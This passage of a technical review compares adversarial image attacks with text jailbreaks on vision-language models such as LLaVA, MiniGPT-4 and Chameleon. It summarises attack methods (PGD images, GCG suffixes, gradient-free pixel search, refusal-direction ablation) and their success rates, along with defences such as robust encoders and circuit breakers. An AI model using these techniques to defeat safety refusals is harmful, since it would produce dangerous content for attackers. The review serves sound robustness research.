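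The count is also a poor guide to whether an attack succeeds. With a budget of 4/255, each colour value can take up to nine levels, so an image of this size carries up to 477,000 bits. At 2/255 the figure is 350,000, about a quarter less. Yet Bailey and colleagues' exact-sentence attack on LLaVA worked 94% of the time at 4/255 and never at 2/255. The distance each value can move therefore matters as well as the number of possible images.

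### How much output can one vector fix?

A more useful measure is how much of the output an attacker can dictate with a given amount of input. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured this on small text models. The attacks were embedding attacks, like those on aligned models described earlier, but their targets were strings of random tokens instead of harmful answers. The attacker controls the vectors of the first a tokens. Fort then finds t_max, the length of target at which the attack succeeds half the time. It grows in proportion to a:

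t_max = κa

The constant κ, which Fort calls the attack multiplier, is the number of output tokens that one vector can fix. To compare vectors with text, Fort converts input and output to bits. Picking one token from a vocabulary of V entries takes log₂ V bits, so κ output tokens amount to κ log₂ V bits. A vector of d numbers, each stored with p bits, gives the attacker dp bits. The ratio of the two is the attack resistance, χ, the number of input bits the attacker needs for each bit of output:

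χ = dp / (κ log₂ V)

If every input bit could fix one output bit, χ would be 1.

Pythia-70M, a 70-million-parameter model from the research group EleutherAI, has vectors of 512 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens, so each token carries log₂(50,304) ≈ 15.6 bits. Fort stored each number with 16 bits, so a vector has 512 × 16 = 8,192 bits. The attack controlled 24.2 output tokens per vector, or 24.2 × 15.6 ≈ 378 bits, so χ is 8,192 / 378 ≈ 21.7.

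Fort also attacked this model with ordinary tokens. The search started with a random 40-token text and went through its first positions one at a time, trying every vocabulary entry at each and keeping the best. It needed about 12 tokens to control one output token, 17 to control two and 33 to control four. Fort's weighted average is 0.12 controlled output tokens per input token. Input and output tokens carry the same number of bits, so χ is 1/0.12, or about 8.3.

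| Pythia-70M | One free vector | One text token |
|---|---|---|
| Bits the attacker sets | 8,192 | 15.6 |
| Output tokens fixed (κ) | 24.2 | 0.12 |
| Output bits fixed | 378 | 1.9 |
| Input bits per output bit (χ) | 21.7 | 8.3 |

One vector therefore fixes about 24 output tokens, while it takes about eight text tokens to fix one. A vector controls about 200 times as much output as a text token, but it also carries about 520 times as many bits. An attacker thus needs only 2.6 times as many bits to control each bit of output with vectors as with text. Fort suggests that text needs fewer bits because the model was trained on tokens and not on arbitrary vectors. On this interpretation, tokenization protects a model mainly by limiting how many bits the attacker controls.

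A better text search would raise the 0.12, but one text token can fix at most about one random output token. An attacker who chooses *a* tokens has Vᵃ possible inputs, and each leads to one output if the model always picks its most probable token. There are Vᵗ possible targets of length *t*, so when *t* is larger than *a*, almost none of them has an input that produces it. Even a perfect search would leave the free vector 24 times ahead on Pythia-70M, and that part of the gap comes from the amount of input.

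Fort also varied the number of values while keeping them smooth. On the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia, some attacks controlled only a random fraction of the numbers in a vector, as little as an eighth. Others had to make one set of vectors work on up to eight texts at once, each with its own target. If f is the fraction and n the number of texts, the law becomes

t_max = κfa / n

Twelve combinations of a, f and n fell on this line. An attacker who controlled half as many numbers could dictate about half as much output, even though the numbers were still continuous.

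### How far the law can be trusted

The 2.6-fold figure assumes that all 16 bits of every number are useful, which Fort doubts. If a model distinguished only about 6 bits' worth of levels, vector and text attacks would need the same number of input bits per output bit, and with fewer than that, vectors would need fewer input bits than text. Counting numbers instead of bits is safer because the count doesn't depend on precision. On Pythia-70M the attacker needs about 21 freely chosen numbers for each output token.

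The greedy text search affects the comparison in the opposite direction. In *Claudini*'s random-token test, 15 input tokens could make Qwen-2.5-7B produce 10 random ones almost perfectly, a rate of 0.67 output tokens per input token instead of 0.12. χ for text is therefore about 1.5 on that model. A model that can follow an instruction to repeat something is easier to steer with text than Pythia-70M, so this doesn't correct Fort's figure, but it suggests that the near-equality per bit may not hold for larger models.

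Fort made the comparison with text on only one model. The vector attacks covered eight, none of them aligned.

| Model | Parameters | Numbers per vector (d) | Output tokens per vector (κ) | χ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 33 million | 768 | 27.2 | 28.9 |
| Pythia | 70 million | 512 | 24.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia | 160 million | 768 | 36.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia | 410 million | 1,024 | 70.1 | 15.0 |
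| Phi-1 | 1.3 billion | 2,048 | 42.8 | 49.0 |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.3 billion | 2,048 | 78.4 | 26.8 |
| Pythia | 1.4 billion | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.3 |
| Pythia | 2.8 billion | 2,560 | 104.9 | 25.0 |

Only the Pythia models fit Fort's description of χ as remarkably constant, between about 16 and 25, and one of those is at 15. Microsoft's Phi-1 is at 49. It is about the same size as the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia and has vectors of the same length, yet one vector fixes only a third as many tokens. The largest Pythia also has longer vectors than the next largest but a lower κ. The number of values is clearly not the only influence. Still, a threefold difference between models is small beside the 200-fold difference between a vector and a text token.

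Random strings are also much harder to make a model output than the texts attackers usually choose. On Vicuna, GCG used 20 attack tokens to produce exact harmful texts averaging 16 tokens, and succeeded in 88% of cases. At Fort's rate, 20 attack tokens would control only two or three output tokens. Ordinary sentences are far more predictable than random tokens, so the attacker has to supply less information to produce them.

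Getting a model to comply with a harmful request takes even fewer bits. If one text in a million made an aligned model comply, specifying such a text would take about 20 bits, and a 20-token suffix from Vicuna's vocabulary has about 300. Nobody has measured the real share, but a calculation like this would explain why text attacks do worse than image attacks mainly when the goal is an exact sentence. It may also explain why the image attacker on Chameleon gained so little from having about 40 times as many bits as the text attacker.

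Image attackers, by contrast, seem to control more values than they need. In the eight models Fort tested, an attacker had to control between 15 and 48 numbers for each output token. At those rates, an attacker who controlled the 24,576 numbers that leave MiniGPT-4's Q-Former could dictate at least 500 tokens. This is a rough extrapolation, since an image can't produce every combination of those numbers, and Fort placed no limit on how far the vectors could move.

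### Fewer pixels and more pixels

Image classifiers allow a cleaner test because researchers can limit how many values the attacker controls without changing the model. In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023), Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues ran PGD on a standard classifier, letting it change only a random subset of the 150,528 colour values in each picture. An attack succeeded if the classifier gave any wrong label. The success rate fell significantly only when the attacker controlled less than about 10% of the values.

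An attacker who controls fewer values can make up for it with a larger budget for changing each one. If the attacker controls m of n values and may change each by at most ε, success depends on the product ε × m/n. An attacker with half the values and a budget of 8/255 does about as well as one with all the values and a budget of 4/255. When success was plotted against this product, the curves for different subsets of values lined up on handwritten digits, small photographs and full-sized photographs.

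A simple linear classifier behaves the same way. It multiplies each value xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds up the results, and the sign of the total decides the label. The attacker moves every value under their control by ε in whichever direction helps, which shifts the total by

ε (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_m|)

For a random subset, this sum averages m/n of the sum over all the weights, with each value contributing a little. If the limit applies to the overall distance between the two images instead of to each value, success depends on ε × √(m/n). Godfrey and colleagues take the match as support for the view that adversarial examples arise because networks behave almost linearly over small distances and have very many inputs.

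They kept the model fixed. What happens when the images themselves get larger? In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) start from one output unit connected to all d colour values. Developers usually begin training with random weights of typical size 1/√d, which keeps the signal from growing as it passes through the layers. An attacker who moves every value by ε in the helpful direction then changes the output by about

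d × ε × 1/√d = ε√d

Going from 224 to 896 pixels per side multiplies d by 16, so the same change per pixel would have four times the effect. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that this scaling holds for a wide class of networks before training. The proof excludes networks with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Current vision encoders and language models all have these connections.

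To test whether the effect survives training, they enlarged small photographs from 32 to up to 256 pixels per side by copying neighbouring pixels, and trained a similar network at each size. Accuracy was the same at every size, but vulnerability grew with √d. Copied pixels add no information, so the extra vulnerability came from the number of values alone.

When Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained the networks against PGD attacks, however, the dependence on image size weakened and eventually disappeared, at about the point where accuracy began to suffer. On photographs that were originally large, adversarial training also gave a better balance of accuracy and robustness at full size than on shrunken copies. Networks can apparently learn to ignore pixels they don't need, though ordinary training doesn't teach them to.

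*Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) repeats the resizing test on three datasets with more kinds of attack and finds a less regular pattern. Robustness generally fell as images grew, but under all the attacks except one it was also worse for very small images. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024) attributes adversarial vulnerability to the gap between the number of input values and the much smaller number of ways in which natural images vary. In one of its experiments, photographs of dogs and churches varied in about the same number of ways at 64, 128 and 320 pixels per side, yet classifiers trained on the larger versions were easier to attack.

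That account would also apply to free vectors, because real tokens fill so little of the embedding space that an attacker can use many directions the model never needed in training.

Controlling more values also makes it easier for an attacker to get a chosen answer instead of just a wrong one. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reports the average squared pixel change an attack needs on image datasets designed to vary only in resolution. On one of them, causing any wrong label took 15 times less change at a resolution of 400 than at 64, and forcing a chosen label took 26 times less. Forcing a chosen label took 3.8 times as much change as causing any wrong label at the lowest resolution and 2.25 times as much at the highest.

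These results concern how small a change can be and still work. They help explain why faint perturbations are enough to attack vision-language models, but a text attacker who is willing to append nonsense does not need to keep the change small. The results also all come from classifiers, which have far fewer possible outputs than a language model.

### A second image or twenty words

If only the number of continuous values mattered, a second image should help an attacker more than a short text. *White-box Multimodal Jailbreaks Against Large Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) tests both on MiniGPT-4. One attack optimized two images together, and the other optimized one image with PGD and a 20-token text suffix with GCG. Both attacks used the same targets, first the set of harmful sentences from Qi and colleagues and then affirmative openings to harmful requests. The table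 gives the percentage of answers judged harmful by hand.

| Attack on MiniGPT-4 | Identity attack | Disinformation | Violence and crime | Malice toward humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two images | 78.5 | 68.9 | 85.3 | 6.7 |
| One image and 20 text tokens | 87.7 | 95.6 | 98.7 | 46.7 |

The image with text did better than two images in every category. Across all categories, 181 of 200 answers were harmful for the image with text and 147 of 200 for two images, based on five answers per instruction and the category sizes implied by the results of Qi and colleagues. Yet the second image added 150,528 continuous values and 32 positions, while the text suffix added 20 tokens from a vocabulary, or about 300 bits.

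Wang and colleagues give two reasons why the two-image attack may have been at a disadvantage. Both images pushed toward the same affirmative opening and together tended to drown out the request, so the model repeated the opening or stopped after it. MiniGPT-4 was also trained on single images paired with text, not on two images in a row. The result therefore doesn't show that text is the stronger channel. When they used only one kind of input and aimed only for affirmative openings, an image succeeded on 83% of 100 test requests and a text suffix on 50%.

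The loss during the combined attack is more informative. Each update to the text lowered it noticeably, even late in the run, after many rounds of PGD on the image. The attacker could still gain from changing the text, even though the image has several thousand times as many bits. Position may also matter, since the suffix comes after the user's request and the image before it, and a count of values doesn't capture this difference.

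### Pixel attacks without the gradient

To isolate smoothness, one would like an attack on the same pixels that doesn't exploit it. Guan, Jin and Wang (2026), in *Crafting Adversarial Inputs for Large Vision-Language Models Using Black-Box Optimization*, go part of the way. Their attack minimizes the usual loss over the pixels but never computes a gradient. At each step it draws a random pattern Δ of changes to all the colour values and runs the model twice, on x + hΔ and on x − hΔ, where h is a small number. The estimated slope for value i is

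gᵢ = [ L(x + hΔ) − L(x − hΔ) ] / (2hΔᵢ)

The attack then takes a PGD step using only the sign of each gᵢ. In effect, it tries a random pattern of small rises and falls, checks whether the pattern or its opposite gives the lower loss, and moves every value in the direction set by the better one. Each step takes two runs of the model, however many pixels there are. The attacker doesn't need the weights but does need the probabilities the model assigns to the target text, which a hosted service may not return.

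The table gives the results on MiniGPT-4 in percent, with the difference from Qi and colleagues' gradient attack in brackets. The last column is the share of toxic continuations on RealToxicityPrompts, scored by Perspective.

| Budget | Identity attack | Disinformation | Violence and crime | Malice toward humanity | Toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 16/255 | 50.0 (−11.5) | 60.0 (+1.1) | 80.0 (0.0) | 50.0 (0.0) | 47.4 (−6.2) |
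| ε = 32/255 | 61.5 (−8.5) | 71.4 (−3.0) | 80.0 (−7.3) | 50.0 (−23.3) | 47.2 (−12.2) |
| ε = 64/255 | 92.3 (+14.6) | 100.0 (+15.6) | 80.0 (−1.3) | 49.6 (−3.7) | 47.2 (−20.0) |
| No limit | 80.0 (+1.5) | 90.0 (−1.1) | 80.0 (−4.0) | 60.0 (−3.3) | 54.1 (−11.9) |

The two attacks score roughly the same on the harmful instructions, but Guan and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge their results and compared them with results that Qi and colleagues had scored by hand. The toxicity comparison is fairer because both groups used the same classifier. The gradient-free attack increased toxicity over an ordinary image by about 40 to 70% as much as the gradient attack did.

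On LLaVA at 16/255, the gradient-free attack produced 61.4% toxic continuations, compared with 30.3% for the gradient attack. The gradient-free attack has less information and shouldn't do better, so the two set-ups probably differed in other ways.

The gradient-free attack was slow: Guan and colleagues ran it for 50,000 iterations, compared with 5,000 for the gradient attack. On MiniGPT-4 it took 55 hours instead of 9, according to their table (their text gives 5 hours for the gradient-free attack, which doesn't fit their description of it as much slower). On LLaVA and InstructBLIP it took about seven to eight times as long as the gradient attack.

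It is also unclear how much the search achieved. The loss fluctuated within a range instead of falling steadily, and in a separate test the share of toxic answers went up and down as iterations rose from 5,000 to 40,000. Any strong noise may disturb the model's refusals, which could explain some of the effect. A comparison with unoptimized noise of the same size would have settled this, but the main experiments do not include one.

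If the search worked, it was because the loss still changed smoothly with the input. A small step and its opposite change a smooth loss by nearly equal amounts in opposite directions, so one of the two almost always helps. In text, a bad replacement rules out only one word at one position, and there is no opposite replacement to try. Text attackers lose little without the gradient, since RAL, which proposes replacements at random, ranked close to the gradient-based GCG.

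Fort's experiments show the same advantage in computation. On Pythia-70M, the vector attack fixed about 24 output tokens with at most 300 gradient steps. Fixing one output token with 12 text tokens took about 600,000 runs of the model, though a shortlist like GCG's would have cut that number considerably.

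## Does the image channel have weaknesses of its own?

An input with many continuous values would be easy to attack whether it held a picture, a sound or a set of freely chosen vectors. But pictures also pass through a vision encoder and a projector that text skips, and developers mostly use text to train models to refuse. An image attack could exploit either of these differences, or a flaw in one model's weights, and continuity would then explain only part of why images are easier to attack than text.

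### Matching any picture to any text

Many open vision-language models, including LLaVA, take their encoder from CLIP, which learned from 400 million pairs of images and captions to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. Salman, Shams and Liu (2024), in *Unaligning Everything*, tested whether an attacker can break this matching at will. They worked mainly with ImageBind, a model that uses a CLIP-type encoder and turns each picture and each text into 1,024 numbers. Given a photograph x and a text t, they adjusted the pixels by gradient descent to reduce

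L(Δ) = ½ ‖ f_I(x + Δ) − f_T(t) ‖²

where f_I(x + Δ) is the vector for the altered photograph and f_T(t) is the vector for the text. The loss is zero when the two vectors coincide. No language model takes part.

The texts were 992 toxic comments, each one to three tokens long. An attempt succeeded if ImageBind, used as a classifier, assigned the altered photograph to the intended comment. Every attempt succeeded. The average ℓ2 distortion was between 0.47 and 0.98, close to the 0.86 that Carlini and colleagues needed to attack LLaVA. The search was slower than theirs, taking roughly 8,000 to 40,000 steps.

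Very different pictures can also end up with nearly the same vector. Salman and colleagues took web photographs of a stop sign, a road intersection, a bridge, a building and a tunnel, and made small changes to each. ImageBind then classified all five as speed limit signs.

An image encoder's output can stay the same when a picture changes completely, yet shift when each pixel changes slightly. Suppose an encoder takes three pixels with brightness levels a, b and c, each from 0 to 255, and outputs 3a + 3b − 6c. A black picture (0, 0, 0) and a white one (255, 255, 255) both give 0. But if each pixel of a grey picture (100, 100, 100) moves by one level, to (101, 101, 99), the output jumps from 0 to 12. ImageBind has about 150,000 input values for its 1,024 outputs, so a picture can change in many directions without affecting the output, and an attacker can add up thousands of tiny changes in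 the directions that do affect it.

Salman and colleagues argue that any model built on the embedding would treat a matched picture the same as its target, but this holds only for models that use the same 1,024-number summary of the whole picture. LLaVA takes a separate vector for each patch, and the experiments did not check what a chat model would answer. The matches are also delicate. Random noise changed the classification of altered pictures much more readily than that of ordinary ones, and the researchers use this difference to detect altered images.

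Like the experiments on image size, these results are about how faint a change can be and still work, so they are of little use for comparing image attacks with text attacks.

### What a sturdier encoder recovers

If the encoder is a weak point, repairing it should make image attacks harder even though the pixels stay as smooth and numerous as before. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, tried this. Their method, FARE, starts from the original encoder φ₀ and trains a copy φ to reduce

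max ‖ φ(z) − φ₀(x) ‖², over all z within ε of x

Here x is a clean image and z is an altered one. Each training step uses ten steps of PGD to search for the z that moves the vector furthest, then updates the encoder's weights to pull that vector back. Two passes over a standard image collection were enough, using about 0.2% of the compute needed to train CLIP. Because clean images keep nearly the same vectors, the new encoder can replace the old one in LLaVA without retraining the projector or the language model.

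An earlier method, TeCoA, trains the encoder to match attacked pictures with their class labels. Its loss depends only on the directions of the encoder's output vectors, so their lengths can change during training, and a language model that takes them as input is also sensitive to length.

The table gives results for LLaVA-1.5 with each encoder. Accuracy is measured on VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs. In the last column, the attacker tried to make the model output one of six chosen sentences exactly, using 25 images for each sentence.

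| Encoder in LLaVA-1.5 | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, ε = 2/255 | Accuracy, ε = 4/255 | Exact sentence obtained, ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.5% | 2.9% | 0.0% | 100% |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 71.7% | 34.9% | 23.0% | 2.0% |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 68.3% | 40.7% | 30.5% | 0% |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 63.2% | 41.0% | 31.7% | 0% |

Attackers lost exact control almost completely, even with 10,000 attack steps per image, but they could still spoil more than half of the correct answers. Accuracy on ordinary pictures also fell, by about 6 points with the stronger FARE encoder and 11 with TeCoA.

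Schlarmann and colleagues then repeated Qi and colleagues' refusal attack on LLaVA-1.5, computing new images for each encoder. The table shows how many of 40 harmful requests the model answered.

| Encoder in LLaVA-1.5 | Ordinary image | ε = 16/255 | ε = 32/255 | ε = 64/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 12 | 24 | 28 | 36 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 13 | 15 | 16 | 23 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 23 |

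With the original encoder, the attack at 32/255 added 16 harmful answers to the 12 that the model gave without it. With FARE, it added 3. At 64/255, the attack added 24 with the original encoder and 10 with FARE, so FARE removed about four fifths of the attack's effect at the smaller budget and three fifths at the larger one.

Schlarmann and colleagues call this test preliminary and warn that it may overestimate robustness. The encoder was trained against changes of 4/255 but held up against changes eight times as large, so the search may have got stuck and missed better images. They also did not test attacks without a pixel limit, where the comparison between image and text attacks is fairest.

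Even so, the result is hard to explain by the interface alone. The language model, the projector and the number of pixels were the same in every row, yet replacing the encoder removed most of the image attack's effect at moderate budgets. The interface explanation could still hold if a more robust encoder moves its vectors less for a given pixel change, so that the attacker reaches fewer soft tokens. Replacing the encoder would then have narrowed the interface. The embedding attacks on text-only models, which have no image encoder, also show that an attacker doesn't need a weak one.

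A model with a repaired image encoder might be easier to attack through text than through images. The shortlist search made an earlier LLaVA comply with 82% of harmful requests, while the image attack at 32/255 reached 40% with FARE. The language models and requests differed, and nobody ran the text search on LLaVA with a repaired encoder, so this is only a guess.

*Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) refines the training by using text as a guide again, to address limitations of both TeCoA and FARE, and reports better robustness in classification. The same kind of repair also worked on UniTok-MLLM's discrete image tokenizer.

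### Refusals learned from text

In designs such as LLaVA, developers add vision to a language model that already refuses harmful requests. The extra training can erode those refusals, which helps text and image attackers alike. It can also leave them working just for requests that arrive as plain text. Only this second effect would favor image attackers over text attackers.

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, write that building a vision-language model accidentally removes some of the language model's safety training. They attacked models built on language models with and without safety training, and optimized images jailbroke all of them in fewer than 500 gradient steps. This could be because the models had lost their refusals, or because the attack was so strong that refusals hardly slowed it.

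Erosion can't have happened in MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP. Both contain a frozen copy of Vicuna, so without a picture they behave exactly like the text model. If they refuse less when given a picture, the picture must be the cause.

A direct test would give a model the same harmful requests with no picture, with a blank or harmless picture, and with the request typed inside the picture, as in the 2023 attack FigStep. Such a test involves no pixel optimization, so the difference between continuous pixels and discrete tokens couldn't explain any change in refusals. The measurements with ordinary pictures cover only part of this test. MiniGPT-4 complied with roughly 40% of harmful instructions when shown an ordinary image, and LLaVA-1.5 with 12 of 40. These figures are baselines for optimized pictures and don't include a comparison with requests sent without a picture, so they show that image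 attackers often started from a model that refused unreliably, but not that the picture was the reason.

In Chameleon, safety training on text alone protected against image attacks at least as well as against text attacks. Rando and colleagues added circuit breakers, the defence that acts on a model's internal states, and trained them only on text. The success rate of separately optimized images fell from 71.3% to 0.0% for the blended design and from 70.0% to 3.8% for the embedding design, while the success rate of the text search fell from 63.8% to 10.0%. Chameleon may be a favorable case, because it was trained on text and images together and represents both as vocabulary entries.

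In the same experiments, however, a known attack on text models failed with image inputs. The attack finds a direction in the model's internal states that is associated with refusal and subtracts it. On Chameleon, it drew harmful answers to 81.3% of unseen requests with text inputs, but with image inputs it could not identify a refusal direction. Rando and colleagues mention this failure only in passing and give no measurements, so it may reflect a weakness of the method.

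Text-only safety training could explain only part of the advantage that image attacks have over text attacks. That advantage was largest when attackers wanted exact control, as when they made LLaVA repeat one chosen sentence. Weak refusal training can't be the cause there, because the sentence was harmless and the model had no reason to refuse it. It could matter for requests that the model would normally refuse, but text attacks have already mostly caught up on those.

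### Images that work on one model only

An attacker with a model's weights can nearly always compute an image that gets past its refusals. Schaeffer and colleagues studied whether such images exploit a weakness common to vision-language models or a flaw in the one model attacked. They used more than 40 open models, including 18 they built by combining three kinds of vision encoder with language models from the Llama, Vicuna, Mistral and Gemma families. They optimized each image on many pairs of harmful requests and answers, and Claude 3 Opus scored how harmful and useful the models' answers were.

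An image optimized against a single model always worked on that model and never on another, even when the two shared an encoder or a language model. Three more images were each optimized against a different group of eight models at once. Each image worked on all eight models in its group, even on requests it had not been optimized for, but on no model outside the group. Attacking eight models took about as many steps as attacking one.

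Images did transfer between models that were nearly the same:

- Four models started from identical weights and differed only in how much image-text data they had trained on. An image computed on one raised the harmfulness score of the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the original.
- An image computed after one pass over the training data still worked partly on slightly later versions of the same model. After three passes the score was about 40%, not far above the 30% without an attack.
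- When the attacker used eight close relatives of a target model, the score came close to its ceiling.

No attack transferred to one closely related model, even when the images were optimized against eight models at once. That model started from the same weights, but its developers first trained the connector between the encoder and the language model on its own, then trained the connector and language model together. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the way image vectors enter the language model is critical to transfer.

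Qi and colleagues found more transfer in 2023, but they used only three models. The table gives the percentage of continuations with at least one toxic attribute on RealToxicityPrompts.

| Image computed on | Tested on MiniGPT-4 | Tested on InstructBLIP | Tested on LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, ordinary image | 34.8 | 34.2 | 9.2 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 67.2 | 57.5 | 17.9 |
| InstructBLIP | 52.4 | 61.3 | 20.6 |
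| LLaVA | 44.8 | 46.5 | 52.3 |

Between MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP, a transferred image produced 54% to 86% of the increase in toxic text that an image computed on the target itself produced. For pairs that include LLaVA, the share was 20% to 45%. These figures somewhat overstate transfer, because Qi and colleagues report only the strongest result from four pixel budgets for each pair. Toxic text is also easier to provoke than a useful answer to a harmful request.

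The two studies may have reached different results because MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP share a frozen Vicuna. In the models that Schaeffer and colleagues used, the language model was trained further after vision was added, so two models that began with the same Vicuna no longer had identical weights. This explanation fits Lin and colleagues' finding that tiny changes in the weights can undo an image attack.

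The attacker's goal also affects transfer. Schlarmann and colleagues computed images that ruin captions on OpenFlamingo, which has the same encoder as LLaVA but a different language model and a different connection between the two. These images cut LLaVA's caption score from 115.5 on ordinary pictures to 25.5. Images computed on LLaVA cut OpenFlamingo's score from 79.7 to 8.3. Replacing the receiving model's encoder with a FARE encoder stopped both attacks. Damage to the encoder's output carries over to other models that use the same encoder. To get a particular answer, the attacker also has to exploit how one language model processes that output, and other models process it differently.

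Text suffixes transfer to other models better than adversarial images do. On LLaVA-1.6, suffixes that Rando and colleagues computed on Chameleon raised the rate of harmful answers from 8.8% to as much as 41.3%, while images raised it to 10.0%. Text transfer was erratic, though, and a suffix optimized on 20 requests instead of 10 gave a rate of only 7.5%.

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that image attacks fail to transfer to other models because there are far more possible images than short texts, so the search can find one that exploits quirks of the model being attacked. Requiring the image to work on eight models at once would still rule out too few images. This would also explain why attacking eight models together was no harder than attacking one.

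Image attacks may fail to transfer partly because of how they are optimized. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) attributes the problem to the usual loss, whose jagged landscape makes images overfit the model they were optimized on. It reports much better transfer with a restricted search and a smoother loss. Schaeffer and colleagues stress that they do not claim transferable images don't exist.

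Flaws peculiar to one model can't explain why image attacks work better than text attacks when the attacker has the weights, because all the models had such flaws. But because these flaws differ between models, an attacker who computes an input on an open model to use against a closed one has, on most of this evidence, a better chance with text.

### Two model families with the same kind of input

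If continuous input alone explained the fragility, models that receive pictures in the same form should be about equally fragile. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Token Manipulation Attacks on Cloud-Edge Inference of Large Vision-Language Models*, altered soft tokens after the encoder had produced them, in three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL and three of InternVL3.5. Without any optimization, they reversed the sign of every number in a randomly chosen 10% of the soft tokens, and in another test they shuffled the order of the soft tokens. The table gives accuracy on MMBench, a general test of questions about images, and OCRBench, a test of reading text in images.

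| Model | MMBench, unaltered | MMBench, 10% reversed | OCRBench, unaltered | OCRBench, 10% reversed | OCRBench, all shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 76.5% | 2.0% | 78.9% | 35.7% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 79.9% | 0.0% | 83.7% | 19.8% | 77.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 88.4% | 0.2% | 84.0% | 2.0% | 78.7% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 81.0% | 27.2% | 81.3% | 18.0% | 22.6% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 83.2% | 79.7% | 82.7% | 68.6% | 22.4% |
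| InternVL3.5-38B | 87.0% | 86.5% | 86.6% | 82.3% | 26.4% |

Reversing a tenth of the soft tokens ruined the performance of every Qwen model. The smallest InternVL model also dropped sharply, while the two larger ones lost between 0.5 and 14 points. When the soft tokens were shuffled instead, the InternVL models mostly failed, but the Qwen models read text almost as well as with the tokens in order.

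The Qwen collapse probably happens because the reversed soft tokens push the language model into a state in which it stops giving usable answers, much as unfamiliar embeddings might do in a text-only model. Loss of information doesn't explain it. The largest Qwen model scored 0.2% on MMBench with a tenth of its soft tokens reversed, but 13.3% when the researchers set all of them to zero, which removes the picture entirely.

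All six models take continuous soft tokens, so continuity can't explain a difference of more than 80 points between them. The researchers attribute the difference to architecture and to how each family combines vision with language, but they ran no experiment that isolates either. Their attacker also had to intercept soft tokens between a user's device and a server, and someone who can only change pixels may not be able to produce a sign reversal. The tests measured accuracy, not refusals. Still, the experiment shows that models can differ greatly in how they handle strange vectors. These differences are a reason for caution about the 2023 comparisons of image and text attacks, most of which used MiniGPT-4 or an early LLaVA.

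## What does attack ease say about the model's concepts?

An image attack may exploit the vision encoder, the connector or quirks of one model's weights, and none of these is obviously a failure to understand pictures. Still, it is tempting to conclude from the ease of the attacks that the model doesn't see as people do. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A computed image easily makes an aligned model behave as an attacker chooses.
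2. Nobody could steer a system with humanlike concepts so easily.
3. So the model's concepts are not humanlike.

Image attacks are easy only under some conditions. The attacker needs the model's weights, and some goals, such as making Qwen2.5-VL produce one particular description, have proved much harder than others. Text attacks now defeat refusals about as often as image attacks, so ease of attack isn't unique to images. The argument depends mostly on the claim about humanlike systems.

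### Agreement everywhere except under attack

Fort, who measured how much output one vector can control, also argues that human and machine vision agree almost everywhere except under attack. People can't write down how they recognize a tortoise, so developers train networks to reproduce the labels people give to photographs. The networks' labels also match people's on new photographs and on photographs with a lot of random noise, and the match has improved as networks and datasets have grown. But it breaks down when someone searches for images that cause errors. An altered picture that fools one classifier often fools others too, while people still see the original content, so Fort thinks humans and machines see in fundamentally different ways.

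A match this good can still fail because failures can be both extremely rare and very numerous. For example, a 224 by 224 photograph has about 10¹⁴³⁶⁴⁰ neighbours if each colour value can change by at most 4/255. If only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of them fooled the model, random sampling would never find one, but about 10¹⁴²⁶⁴⁰ would exist, and an attacker could use gradients to find them.

The comparison with people is uneven, since attackers can compute gradients through a network but not through a brain. Fort believes that no small change would make a person see a cat as a rocket, even if an attacker had that access, while others expect that such changes exist. Altered images do partly fool people who see them for only about 40 to 60 milliseconds. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) also describes tests in which people guessed which label a computer would give to an adversarial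 image, which is much easier than making the same mistake themselves. Their guesses were well above chance for most of the images.

Fort's evidence suggests that machine vision is largely humanlike, in the sense that it gives the same answers as people on the pictures people ordinarily see. It is clearly not humanlike if the term requires the same answers on every picture an attacker could build, but nobody has been able to run the same test on people.

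### Predictive patterns that people can't see

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) provides the best evidence that attacks reveal what a model has learned. It argues that attacks exploit non-robust features, which are patterns that do predict the right answer but that a small change can reverse.

A feature, in their definition, is any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y · f(x) is above zero on average. It is robust if this average stays above zero when an attacker makes the worst permitted change δ to each image:

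average over images of [ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

Suppose a classifier has to tell cats (+1) from dogs (−1). A feature for ear shape is +1 or −1 and matches the label 90% of the time, so the average of the feature times the label is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the attacker's budget can move the feature by only 0.1, the average falls only to 0.7 and the feature is robust. A feature for some faint texture has an average of 0.5, but the same budget can move it by 2. The average then falls to −1.5, so the texture now indicates the wrong animal. Ordinary training rewards the classifier for using both features.

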